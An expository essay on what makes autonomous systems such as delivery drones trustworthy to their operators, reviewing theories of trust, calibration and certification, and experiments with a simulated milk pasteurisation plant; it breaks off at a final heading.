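# What makes an autonomous system trustworthy to its human operators

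## The difference between trusting a system and its being trustworthy

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person commanding every step, such as an aircraft autopilot, a driverless car or a delivery drone. Most such systems have an operator, a person who uses or supervises the system and can step in, as distinct from its designers, its regulators and the public who live around it. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to intervene or leave the system alone. Engineers and psychologists have studied that decision for half a century, often as a question of trust. In their research review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with one another.

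Trust is an operator's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so an operator can distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't. Lee and See mention workers in paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit, and a cruise ship's crew who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for a day.

### One pilot and ten drones

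Trevor Wischnewsky supervises delivery drones over Dallas for Flytrex, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. The drones carry cargo to homes and businesses within three miles, and he has up to ten in the air at once. He follows the deliveries from an operations centre through GPS, lasers and other sensors, and takes over only if something goes wrong. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and he brought it back.

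The rest of the drone delivery industry works in much the same way. The State Attorneys General's *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the routine. A pilot enters the flight information, software coordinates the routes so that drones do not collide, and several flights then run automatically unless the pilot has to intervene. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) allows for up to 1,150 deliveries from a single hub on an average day. A hub that busy could hardly give every drone its own pilot, so when a gust arrives, the pilot has to judge whether that drone can handle the wind. If he intervenes needlessly, he delays a delivery and takes his attention off nine other aircraft. If he wrongly leaves the drone alone, it may come down on a street, and the FAA has authorised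 delivery drones that weigh up to 110 pounds.

*Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for a command before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine can carry out the whole task while the person watches and may veto or stop it. Nahavandi's example of the first is the Patriot anti-missile system, which selects a target by rules that people have set but does not fire until its operator confirms. His example of the second is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles. Once someone has switched it on, it searches, tracks and fires by itself, but its supervisor has an abort button.

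The practical difference between the two arrangements is that when the operator does nothing, the Patriot holds its fire and the Phalanx shoots. A supervisor with a veto who is distracted or unsure therefore lets the action go ahead. Requiring a command for each step does not solve this if the operator confirms everything without looking. Wischnewsky is on the loop and cannot study ten drones at once, so part of his job is deciding which of them he can leave unwatched.

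### Attitude, behaviour and the machine itself

Lee and See define trust as the operator's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable. Trust is needed only when both conditions hold, so an operator doesn't need to trust a drone that is locked in a hangar or one whose every movement is certain in advance. Theories differ on what goes into the attitude, but many include competence, predictability and good intentions.

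Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system or acting on its output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an automatic aid but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. A pilot supervising ten drones may leave nine of them alone because he is busy with a crisis on the tenth, so his behaviour doesn't show whether he trusts them.

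Compliance is the part of reliance in which an operator acts when the system prompts or raises an alert. Suppose the drone software has a low-battery alarm. The pilot complies if he brings the drone home when the alarm sounds. He also relies on the alarm whenever he doesn't check the battery gauge because no alarm has sounded. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), like many who study alarms, use "reliance" only for this second behavior. They separate the two because different faults reduce them. False alarms mainly make people respond slowly or not at all, while dangers the alarm misses make people go back to checking the gauges themselves.

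The literature does not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Nahavandi first describes trust as an operator's willingness to rely on a system, but two pages later also defines it as the system's ability to perform its task successfully. Under the second definition, we could not say that an operator trusts a system that cannot do its task, though that is the mistake we most need to be able to describe.

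*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 MITRE paper by Andrew Lacher, distinguishes a machine's competency from a person's confidence in it. (MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the government.) Competency comes from the hardware, the algorithms and the quality of the engineering, and does not depend on anybody being able to measure it. Confidence depends partly on test results, but also on experience, culture and whatever the person happens to have seen. In the paper's example, a teenager who grew up with smartphones will probably have more confidence in a self-parking car than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil, though the car parks equally well for both.

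MITRE defines trustworthiness as a system's competency relative to its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. A drone that strays off course once in ten thousand flights may be trustworthy enough to carry sandwiches over a car park but not to cross a school playground at break. People can therefore make a system more trustworthy without improving it, by giving it less to do. MITRE cites the precedent of twin-engine airliners, which regulators allow to fly farther from the nearest diversion airport as confidence in their engines grows.

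MITRE concludes that trust should not exceed trustworthiness, then restates this as a rule that authority should correspond to the system's *demonstrated* competency. The restatement is weaker than it looks, because a system's real competency is hidden and may be higher or lower than its test record suggests. In practice, operators and regulators have only that record to rely on.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, terms researchers take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will have to work with it. Abuse can lead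 to both misuse and disuse. Here too, attitude does not fully determine behaviour. For example, a pilot who badly overtrusts his drones will not misuse them in a gale if his company orders every drone home.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. That sounds simple until one asks whether it has to match on average or on each occasion.

### Calibration in clear weather and in fog

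Suppose a drone has to judge whether the ground below it is clear before it lowers a parcel. Out of 100 judgements, 80 happen in clear weather and 20 in fog. The software is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. The pilot, working alone from the same pictures, is right 80% of the time in either. The figures are invented, but the software's lower accuracy in fog is realistic. Nahavandi notes that the sensors of autonomous systems are highly susceptible to degradation in poor weather. The number of correct judgements depends on when the pilot chooses to rely on the software.

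| Policy | Right in clear weather (of 80) | Right in fog (of 20) | Right in total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the system | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Never rely on it | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Rely on it only in clear weather | 76 | 16 | 92 |

Suppose a pilot believes that the system is right 88% of the time, whatever the weather. His estimate matches the system's average accuracy, but it is 7 points too low in clear weather and 28 points too high in fog. The two errors cancel only because clear weather is four times as common. Since he is right 80% of the time on his own, he always relies on the system and makes 12 wrong judgements in every 100. He would make only 8 if he relied on it only in clear weather.

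His trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and his trust has none, since 60% and 95% look the same to him. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Trust with high temporal specificity would fall when the fog came in and recover when it lifted.

The example also shows that a pilot can be wrong about the numbers and still act well. One who thinks the software is right 85% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog is mistaken about both, but he still makes the best choice every time because each estimate falls on the correct side of his own 80%. A pilot who judges the software accurately but thinks he himself is right 97% of the time will never rely on it, and will be right only 80% of the time. The software's average accuracy also depends on where the drone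 flies. On a coast with fog more than about 43% of the time, always relying on the same software becomes worse than never relying on it.

Real work is harder than this. The pilot has to notice the fog, and if he recognises it only half the time, his total drops from 92 to 90. Taking over one drone also leaves him less attention for the other nine, which may need it. And the total gives every error equal weight, though lowering a parcel onto a child is plainly worse than setting it down in an empty flower bed.

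### Why more trust is not the aim

Much writing on autonomous systems treats trust as something to increase. Nahavandi argues that people must have a high level of trust in systems with a human on the loop before they will accept them in daily life, and recommends measures that would increase it. More trust is an understandable goal for a manufacturer, but it is only sometimes right for the operator. If the pilot who never relies on the software starts using it in clear weather, his score rises by 12 points, but he loses 4 of those points if he also uses it in fog.

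Experiments with alarms show a similar pattern. In a study by Bailey and Scerbo that Onnasch and colleagues review, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic aid, which was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time, monitored the displays for faults. The better the aid, the worse people were at catching the faults it missed. But a better aid also leaves fewer faults to miss, and when Wickens and Dixon pooled 22 studies, they found that person and machine together caught more as the machine became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability (give or take five points), the pair did worse than people with no aid, so even trusting the aid enough to switch it on was too much trust. This threshold doesn't hold in every case. In Onnasch and colleagues' own experiment, people whose alarm caught just under 69% of faults still did better at the monitoring task than people without one, though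 they had to use more attention and did worse on a task they performed at the same time.

Operators who seem to trust a system too little may also have good reasons. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one drone flight in a thousand develops a motor fault, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 2% of healthy flights. In a thousand flights the pilot hears about 21 alarms, of which one is real. Telling him that the alarm catches every fault would not help. He may still be wrong to ignore it, because a one-in-21 chance of a crash may justify a check, depending on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a crash would do to others. When an operator's trust doesn't match a system's trustworthiness, the remedy may be to correct the operator's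 beliefs, but it may as easily be to fix the machine or reduce its authority.

Checking whether operators' trust fits their machines takes several kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. Theories identify what to look for, but seldom how much each factor matters. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the system's reliability and so knows exactly how much trust it deserves, but the participants are often students (Onnasch and colleagues tested 65, none of whom had used the simulator before) and nobody gets hurt when they are wrong. Questionnaires measure attitudes but can miss behaviour. Pooling many studies gives more stable averages, but mixes tasks that may have little in common. Accident reports and court cases involve real stakes, but they over-represent failure because flights on which the pilot was right to do nothing aren't recorded in them. Studies of systems in service do include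 those flights, but usually have no independent measure of how well the system performed at the time. Certification tests come closest to measuring the machine itself, but they do so against stated requirements for a stated use, and don't show what happens outside that use or how operators will interpret the certificate.

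## What the theories say trust is made of

Most theories of trust in machines began as theories of trust between people. To explain why an operator leaves a controller running or switches it off, researchers borrowed from sociology, where trust includes what patients expect of their doctors, and from psychological studies of couples. They then had to decide what the borrowed terms could mean for a pump or a drone, and many of the field's disagreements stem from that decision.

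### Muir's grid

Bonnie Muir developed the most influential early theory in 1987 and 1994 by combining two accounts of trust between people. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) explains how they fit together.

Muir took three expectations from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who described them in 1983. *Persistence* is the expectation that the natural and moral order will carry on as before. A drone pilot expects cold weather to drain batteries faster tomorrow, as it does today. *Technical competence* is the expectation that a partner can do the job. The pilot expects the drone to hold its position in a gust while it lowers a parcel. *Fiduciary responsibility* is the expectation that a partner will put the other person's interests first when duty requires it. The pilot, who would have to live with the consequences of an accident, expects the software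 to abandon a dangerous delivery even if the company loses money on the flight.

Muir took three stages in the growth of trust from the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships in 1985. Trust begins with *predictability*, which concerns particular acts. A drone pilot who has seen the drone slow down before every descent expects it to do so again. Next comes *dependability*, which concerns character. After watching the drone cope with wind, rain and a lost signal, the pilot regards it as a machine he can rely on, whatever it is doing. The last stage, *faith*, goes beyond the evidence. The pilot sends the drone out in snow, though he has never seen it fly in those conditions.

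Muir combined the expectations and the stages in a grid. In the row for competence, the operator notices that the machine behaves predictably, then concludes that it is dependable, and eventually believes that it will stay dependable. The row for responsibility follows the same progression. She also drew on the engineer Jens Rasmussen to divide competence into skill, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. A drone that hovers steadily shows skill, and one that flies home when its battery runs low follows a rule. To work out where to land after an unforeseen failure, a drone would need something like knowledge. An operator could sensibly trust a drone to hover and fly home without trusting it to improvise.

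The grid's only entry for competence at the earliest stage is that the machine's behaviour is predictable. This is a weakness that matters to operators, because a machine can be predictable and still do its job badly. For example, a drone might set every parcel down two metres too far to the left.

Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order as trust in a partner. When she and Neville Moray tested this in 1996, they found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the beginning and predictability at the end. In Jieun Lee's replications, dependability was generally the best predictor from the start. Lee and See explain the 1996 result by noting that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had any record of how well it ran, so they had little else to base their trust on.

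### Kinds of information instead of stages

Lee and See therefore give up the fixed order. They say trust draws on three kinds of information about the automation, and an operator may start from whichever is available. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability and ability. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

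Operators can also reason from one kind of information to another. A pilot who learns that a drone finds the ground by laser can guess that it will work poorly in fog before he has seen it fail. A pilot who learns that it was designed for suburban gardens will hesitate to use it at a fifth-floor balcony. When such guesses turn out wrong, or when the machine's behaviour contradicts its stated purpose, operators trust it less. Lee and See use these inferences to explain why trust sometimes survives a fault and sometimes collapses. Trust is more likely to survive when it has several bases than when it has only one, such as a record of reliability.

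Their three kinds of information correspond closely to a scheme from research on organisations. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people judge others by their ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means having the skills to get results in a particular field, integrity means following principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence means having motives that agree with that person's own. For a drone, ability might be landing accurately, integrity might be obeying the same no-fly rules on every flight, and benevolence might be putting the pilot's concern for bystanders ahead of the timetable.

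Mayer and his colleagues treat these as grounds for trust and define trust itself as a willingness to be vulnerable. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent psychology, cites a study of 20 AI systems in which the balance between the grounds varied. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, and morality for autonomous killer drones. That suggests benevolence matters for trust in AI systems as well as in people, although presumably few of the raters had operated such drones.

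Engineers have tended to start from properties they could measure. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, returns to a list of seven attributes that he first proposed in the 1980s:

- reliability: the automation makes few errors
- usefulness: it does what matters most
- robustness: it can handle variations of the task
- understandability: the user can see how and why it acts
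- explication of intent: it tells the user what it will do next
- familiarity: the user has experience with it
- dependence: the user needs it, compared with other ways of doing the job

Sheridan treats the first five as aspects of the machine's trustworthiness and assigns the last two to the user. For example, a screen that shows a drone pilot the next turn before the drone makes it would be explication of intent. If the pilot had no way to fly ten drones by hand, that would be dependence.

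He then compares his list with the six attributes that Muir and Moray used: reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. Reliability appears on both lists. He treats dependability as another way to describe usefulness, competence as almost a synonym for robustness, and predictability as similar to understandability, since people can foresee what a machine will do if they understand how it works. Familiarity and knowledge of the machine's intent encourage faith, and familiarity and dependence lead users to see the machine as responsible.

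Some of these pairings are loose. A pilot who has watched a drone for a year can predict what it will do without understanding it, and explication of intent seems a closer match for predictability. Depending on a machine is also no reason to think it responsible, since people depend on the only lift in a building even if the owner maintains it badly. Sheridan concedes that the terms may not quite correspond and that he has no empirical data.

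Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies in 2015, classify trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's mood or self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it exists before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar machines, and the rest develops as the operator watches the system perform. A pilot may think a drone is competent because he thinks well of machines in general, because the day is calm, or because it has landed safely 500 times, but only the landing record gives him much information about that drone.

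| Scheme | Predictability | Competence | Responsibility (serving the operator's interests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Persistence comes closest | Technical competence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | The opening stage | No separate place | Faith comes closest |
| Muir | A stage in the growth of every expectation | An expectation | An expectation |
| Sheridan | Understandability, by his own pairing | Robustness, by his own pairing | No separate place; he derives it from familiarity and dependence |
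| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | No separate place; consistency belongs with integrity | Ability | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Usually performance | Performance | Purpose |
| Hoff and Bashir | Learned trust | Learned trust | No separate place |

Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, see the field converging on performance, process and purpose. Competence does fit clearly into nearly every row, but predictability is classified inconsistently. Lee and See list it under performance in their definition, but put one author's "predictability" under process when they sort the terms of older studies. If a researcher reports that performance drives trust, readers therefore cannot tell whether operators cared about the machine's competence or its predictability.

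Lewis and colleagues cite experiments in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust when people knew about them beforehand, and suggest that predictability may matter at least as much as reliability. A pilot who knows about the two-metre error can correct for it by aiming two metres to the right.

### Where certification fits

Certification comes from engineering and regulation, and none of these schemes lists it as a component of trust. Nahavandi defines it as the formal means by which a regulator confirms that an autonomous system's components perform as expected, and argues that people need certification in order to trust machines they only supervise. He calls the goal "certifiable trust", though the regulator examines the machine's competency rather than the operator's confidence in it.

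A certificate is evidence about a system, while dependability and faith are an operator's beliefs about its character. The operator may give the evidence too much weight, too little or none. Most of the evidence concerns competence. It also bears on predictability if the tests cover how the system fails, but it may provide little information about whose interests the software serves first.

Lee and See describe one way such evidence could lead to trust. People often judge by category. For example, they may trust an engineer they have never met because they know engineers have a certain education and answer to regulators. A certificate puts a drone in the category of approved aircraft, so the pilot does not have to investigate it himself. Lee and See warn that this kind of trust is fragile, because assurances about normal operation do not apply when something abnormal happens. Everett and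 colleagues add that developers could misuse labels for "trustworthy" AI to win trust their products have not earned, much as companies advertise products as greener than they are.

If operators use a certificate only as a substitute for experience, an experiment should find that telling them about it raises their trust before they first use a system, and matters less once they have seen the system perform. If the effect were just as large after months of use, operators would be treating the certificate as more than a substitute.

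### What would prove a theory wrong

Lewis and colleagues report that some critics have dismissed trust in automation as an unfalsifiable "folk model", an everyday idea without clear empirical grounding. These critics object that researchers have applied the word to very different tasks and effects, from accepting a computer's classification of a target to dealing with an erratic controller in an industrial plant.

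The idea of excessive trust can become circular. An investigator might conclude that a pilot trusted a drone too much when the only evidence is that he missed a faulty motor. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes a real case. Researchers had called operators complacent because they missed faults in a highly reliable system. Moray re-analysed the work in 1999 and concluded that the operators had most probably checked their displays about as often as they should have. Even the best possible checking misses some faults, so a missed fault alone doesn't show complacency.

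Kelly and colleagues also looked at reports on Short-term Conflict Alert, which warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are about to come too close. Britain tested it extensively before putting it into service in 1996. The reports covered nuisance alerts, effectiveness, training and displays, but never used the word "trust". Evidently engineers can evaluate a safety system without the concept of trust. Controllers may still have trusted the system, since people can trust something without using the word.

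Lewis and colleagues answer the critics by pointing to work that has begun to connect the effects, though they agree that researchers still need to measure them together, in the same people doing the same task. They also propose a stricter standard, under which trust is a useful addition only if it helps researchers predict an operator's use of a machine more accurately than they can from reliability alone, which use already tracks. For purpose and process, the evidence has mostly been correlations between questionnaire answers and use, which is weak support because people may describe a machine favourably as a result of already using it.

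Still, "unfalsifiable" is too strong, because Muir's order of stages was tested and failed. Another testable idea is that operators choose automatic control when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves, and manual control when they don't. Lee and Moray's experiments supported it, but Lewis and colleagues cite a later experiment, with a higher level of automation, that did not.

The other schemes also rule out some results, though not always explicitly. Lee and See's account would be undermined if the information operators started with made no difference to their trust. To test this, an experimenter could let some trainee pilots read what a drone was designed to do and show others only its flight record. If the account is right, early trust should depend on the drone's purpose in the first group and on its performance in the second.

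An experiment could test whether benevolence matters for machines, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman propose it does for people, by holding the software's ability constant. All the pilots would see the same landings, but half would learn that the software puts bystanders first and half that it puts delivery times first. If both halves trusted it equally, benevolence would not be affecting their trust. Under Hoff and Bashir's layered model, a pilot's general attitude to automation should matter most before he has used the drone. If a questionnaire from before his first flight still predicted his trust after 500 flights as well as the drone's record did, learned trust would be much less important than they suppose.

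Sheridan's list is harder to refute because he holds that the importance of each attribute depends entirely on context. He argues that reliability is critical in a nuclear power station's automatic shutdown system and almost everything else is irrelevant, whereas a buyer may return a coffee machine because it is ugly. Almost any result would fit that view unless the researcher said in advance which attribute should matter. The shutdown example does imply, however, that once engineers know how reliable the mechanism is, a clearer explanation of how it works should barely change their trust.

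### Knowing what a system will do and knowing why

Heather Roff and David Danks, who wrote about autonomous weapons in 2018, distinguish trust based on predictability from what they call interpersonal trust. The first needs only consistent behaviour, whereas the second requires an understanding of the system's values, beliefs and dispositions. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for British defence project teams, summarises their argument.

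Roff and Danks think that predictability may be enough for operators to trust simple tools that follow fixed rules in well-defined settings. A pilot doesn't need to know why a drone flies home at 20% battery if it always does so. But a system that learns and adapts may do something it has never done before, so its past behaviour can be a poor guide. The operator needs to know its goals and what it would sacrifice to reach them. Roff and Danks argue that armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons in ways that don't give operators this knowledge. They recommend training operators in how the system makes decisions, designing it to be transparent and evaluating it continuously.

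"Interpersonal" may not be the right word, since none of the remedies requires a weapon to have beliefs. They would give operators information about how a system works and how well it has done, which Lee and See would call process and performance. A more modest version of the argument seems right, namely that process information becomes more valuable as situations become less familiar.

Operators may not be able to get such information, which is the harder problem. Sheridan wrote in 2019 that it was essentially impossible to understand how a large neural network reached its decisions. To the extent that this is true, training can teach operators how a system tends to behave but not why. Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people trust systems more when they can interpret them. Interpretability that doesn't increase trust hasn't necessarily failed, since an operator who understands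 a system better may find good reasons to trust it less.

Roff and Danks's claim can also be tested. One group of operators could spend an hour learning how a system chooses its actions, while a second group spends the same hour watching it work. If the claim is right, the groups should do about equally well on routine missions, but the first group should be better at deciding when to step in on missions unlike any they have seen. If the first group is no better, knowing why the system acts as it does adds little beyond knowing what it does.

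### Whether a machine can be responsible

In Muir's theory, responsibility is the expectation that a machine will serve the operator's interests. A machine might meet this expectation yet be unable to bear responsibility in the legal and ethical sense, which concerns who must answer when something goes wrong.

According to Everett and colleagues, some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. These philosophers argue that real trust depends on the other party's goodwill or its response to moral commitments, and that a machine has neither. One critic calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Everett and colleagues answer that, even if this is correct, people do treat machines as social agents. Participants in one study thought it natural to say that they trusted an AI, but not that they trusted the moon or the number five.

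These positions are compatible, because one is about what machines are and the other about how people treat them. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. So a pilot who feels that the drone "puts safety first" is trusting the engineers who set the software's priorities and the company that told them what to prioritise. He can question those people, and he has reason to do so again after each software update, since the priorities may have changed even if the drone looks and sounds the same.

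Sheridan goes further and applies six moral terms from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to the machine: care, liberty, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In his version, loyalty is how well the automation remembers and adapts to each user's way of working, and fairness includes not demanding more speed or skill than the user has. These may be good design goals, but a machine can meet all of them without owing anyone anything, so meeting them does not make it able to take the blame.

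Machines may nevertheless change how responsible people feel. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. Lee and See describe a result that seems at first to conflict with this. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people run a simulated plant and delegate part of it either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. Worries about how others saw them affected delegation to the person but not to the machine. Operators may have felt ultimately responsible when working with a machine, but shared the responsibility when working with a person.

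Both results could be true, since one experiment compares working with a machine to working alone, and the other compares it to working with a human partner. An operator may feel less responsible with a machine than alone, but more responsible than with a colleague. Unlike a colleague, however, a machine cannot be held accountable for its part. Everett and colleagues report a related concern that calling AI trustworthy may draw attention away from its developers, who can be held accountable.

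### Where calibration runs out

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to how researchers use trust, especially to calibration as the standard for good decisions. In bidirectional alignment, people and AI systems work out goals and uncertainties together.

In one hypothetical case, a hiker is at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's accuracy on the question it answered, but that question was too narrow. She might have done better to wait, turn back or call somebody who knew the area.

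Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes that somebody can establish the correct answer, that the standard for judging the system stays the same, and that the goals and options are already settled. These assumptions may hold when a drone judges whether the ground below it is clear. They often fail in what decision theorists call large-world problems, where people cannot list all the possible outcomes and may still be working out what they want. For these problems, Benk and Sokol want researchers to study how people and AI systems define the problem and choose a strategy, since trusting the machine is only one of several strategies.

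Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues have built a model of reliance from statistical decision theory, with known values for each outcome and an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol respond that such a model works only once the problem has been settled, and that settling it is the difficult part. They admit that their own view also has a difficulty, because researchers who judge a decision by how well the person made it may have to call the hiker's choice a success, which most people would find absurd.

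The argument is narrower than the title suggests. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant. But their position is in tension with Lee and See's view that trust guides people precisely when a system is too complex to understand fully and nobody anticipated the situation. Perhaps both are right, and operators depend most on trust when it is hardest to check whether that trust is justified.

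A drone pilot faces both kinds of problem. There is a correct answer to whether one drone can land in a given wind, but the decision to keep ten of them flying as a storm approaches depends on how he weighs late deliveries against small risks to strangers, and on whether it occurs to him to ground the whole fleet. Benk and Sokol offer an argument without an experiment, but this case suggests a way to test it. Some pilots could train until their trust in the software's advice on individual flights was well calibrated, while others practised setting out their goals and options before consulting it. If the first group handled the storm just as well as the second, calibration would be a better general standard than Benk and Sokol allow.

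## Experiments on competence and predictability

To test whether operators care more about a machine's competence or its predictability, an experimenter needs machines that have one without the other. Around 1990, Neville Moray, Bonnie Muir and John Lee came close to separating the two with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant.

### The simulated dairy

Muir and Moray reported two experiments with the plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). In the version Jieun Lee later reprogrammed for her replication, raw milk runs into a large vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator controls the heater by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or let an automatic controller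 match it to the rate of incoming milk. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry, which shuts down the plant.

The experimenters introduced faults into the pump and its display. In the replication, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested, always 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The display was accurate, read 10% too high or contained a random error. Combining the three pump settings with the three display settings gave nine plants, and each operator ran every plant four times. After each run, operators marked their answers on 100-millimetre lines from "not at all" to "extremely high". The questions included how far they trusted the pump overall, whether it produced the flow they had requested (competence) and whether they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability).

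Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second. The pump with the constant error delivers 22, while the pump with the variable error delivers between 19.6 and 20.4 about two-thirds of the time. The second pump is far more accurate, and so more competent, but the first is more predictable. An operator who has worked out the first pump's error can ask for 18.2 litres and get 20, but can't correct the second pump's error because it changes at random.

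*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four more experiments on a semi-automatic version of the plant, where operators could choose between manual control and three automatic controllers. Some of the faults Lee introduced were brief and others continued.

The samples were small. Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students, which she describes as an increase on the original number, but had to discard the results of three who failed to keep enough milk in the vat. That left nine, one fewer than the ten she had calculated she needed. Each student rated the pump many times under every condition, which helps, but one unusual operator can still noticeably shift an average of nine.

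### How trust fell and recovered

In John Lee's first experiment, both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. According to Lewis and colleagues, when a fault continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the fault remained. Jieun Lee adds that trust did not return to its earlier level. Small faults had little effect on trust, while large ones reduced it and slowed its recovery.

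During the first few trials, operators probably trusted the machine more than its current performance justified. After a brief fault, they may have trusted it too little, because their trust was still low once the machine was working again. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low temporal specificity. This can be reasonable, since a pump that failed a minute ago may soon fail again, and one good trial is weak evidence that it won't.

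The reason trust recovered while the fault continued is less clear. Operators may have learned to predict the fault and allow for it, or they may have lowered their expectations. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by reversing the fault late in the session, so that a pump that had always delivered too much began to deliver too little. Operators who had learned to allow for the old fault should lose trust again, while those who had lowered their expectations might hardly react.

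### Constant and variable errors

Lewis and colleagues report that in Muir and Moray's experiments, faults of varying size reduced trust more than large constant ones did. Operators also came to trust a poor but consistent pump more as they used it. According to Jieun Lee, whose own results were different, trust grew with experience when the pump worked perfectly or had a constant error, but not when its error varied.

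| Pump | Flow when the operator asks for 20 litres a second (replication) | Trust with experience, 1996 | Trust from first to fourth run, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20 | Grew | Grew from 77.5 to 81.7 |
| Constant error | 22 | Grew | No significant change |
| Variable error | Usually 19.6 to 20.4 | Did not grow | Grew from 76.9 to 80.4 |

The 1996 result makes sense if operators value predictability. They can apply what they learn about a constant error in one run to the next, but when the error varies, they learn only that the pump is erratic, however long they work with it.

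The replication may not have found the same pattern because the students didn't understand the faults. Nine of the 12 told Jieun Lee that they had noticed errors, but they couldn't say how the errors differed, so the constant error was predictable to them only in principle. Jieun Lee also suggests that the students cared a great deal about their scores. They scored about 91% with the constant error and 95% with the variable one, so they may have trusted the pump that performed better.

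A third possibility is that the difference between the pumps in how trust changed over the runs arose by chance. The difference was statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.04), but Jieun Lee also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the same data. It was 0.01, meaning that the data were about 100 times as likely under the model without this difference. Her evidence that a randomly wrong display reduced trust was much stronger. Trust averaged 83 with an accurate display and 75 with the random one, and the Bayes factor for an effect was over 6,000.

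Even in the original experiments, Muir and Moray found that trust mostly changed very little with experience, and its growth with the constant error was one of a few exceptions. They concluded that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. The case for predictability is that a consistent error still seems to have reduced trust in the pump less than an erratic one, provided that operators could recognise the consistency.

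The ratings cannot separate the components of trust very cleanly. In the replication, responsibility predicted overall trust better than competence did. But operators rated responsibility by whether the pump performed the task it was designed for and kept the right volume in the system, which sounds a lot like competence. Answers to the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.79 overall and as high as 0.97 on one plant. Neither set measured whether operators believed that the pump served their interests, so the finding provides little evidence about responsibility in the sense that Muir took from Barber.

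The two studies also differed in how much operators used the pump's automatic controller. Muir and Moray's operators used it about 12% of the time, and Jieun Lee's about 64%. She suggests that people had grown used to automation in the intervening decades, though the students may also have lacked confidence in their manual control. The two groups based their ratings on rather different experience, since an operator who controls a pump by hand learns little about how well its automatic controller works.

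### Faults that people know about

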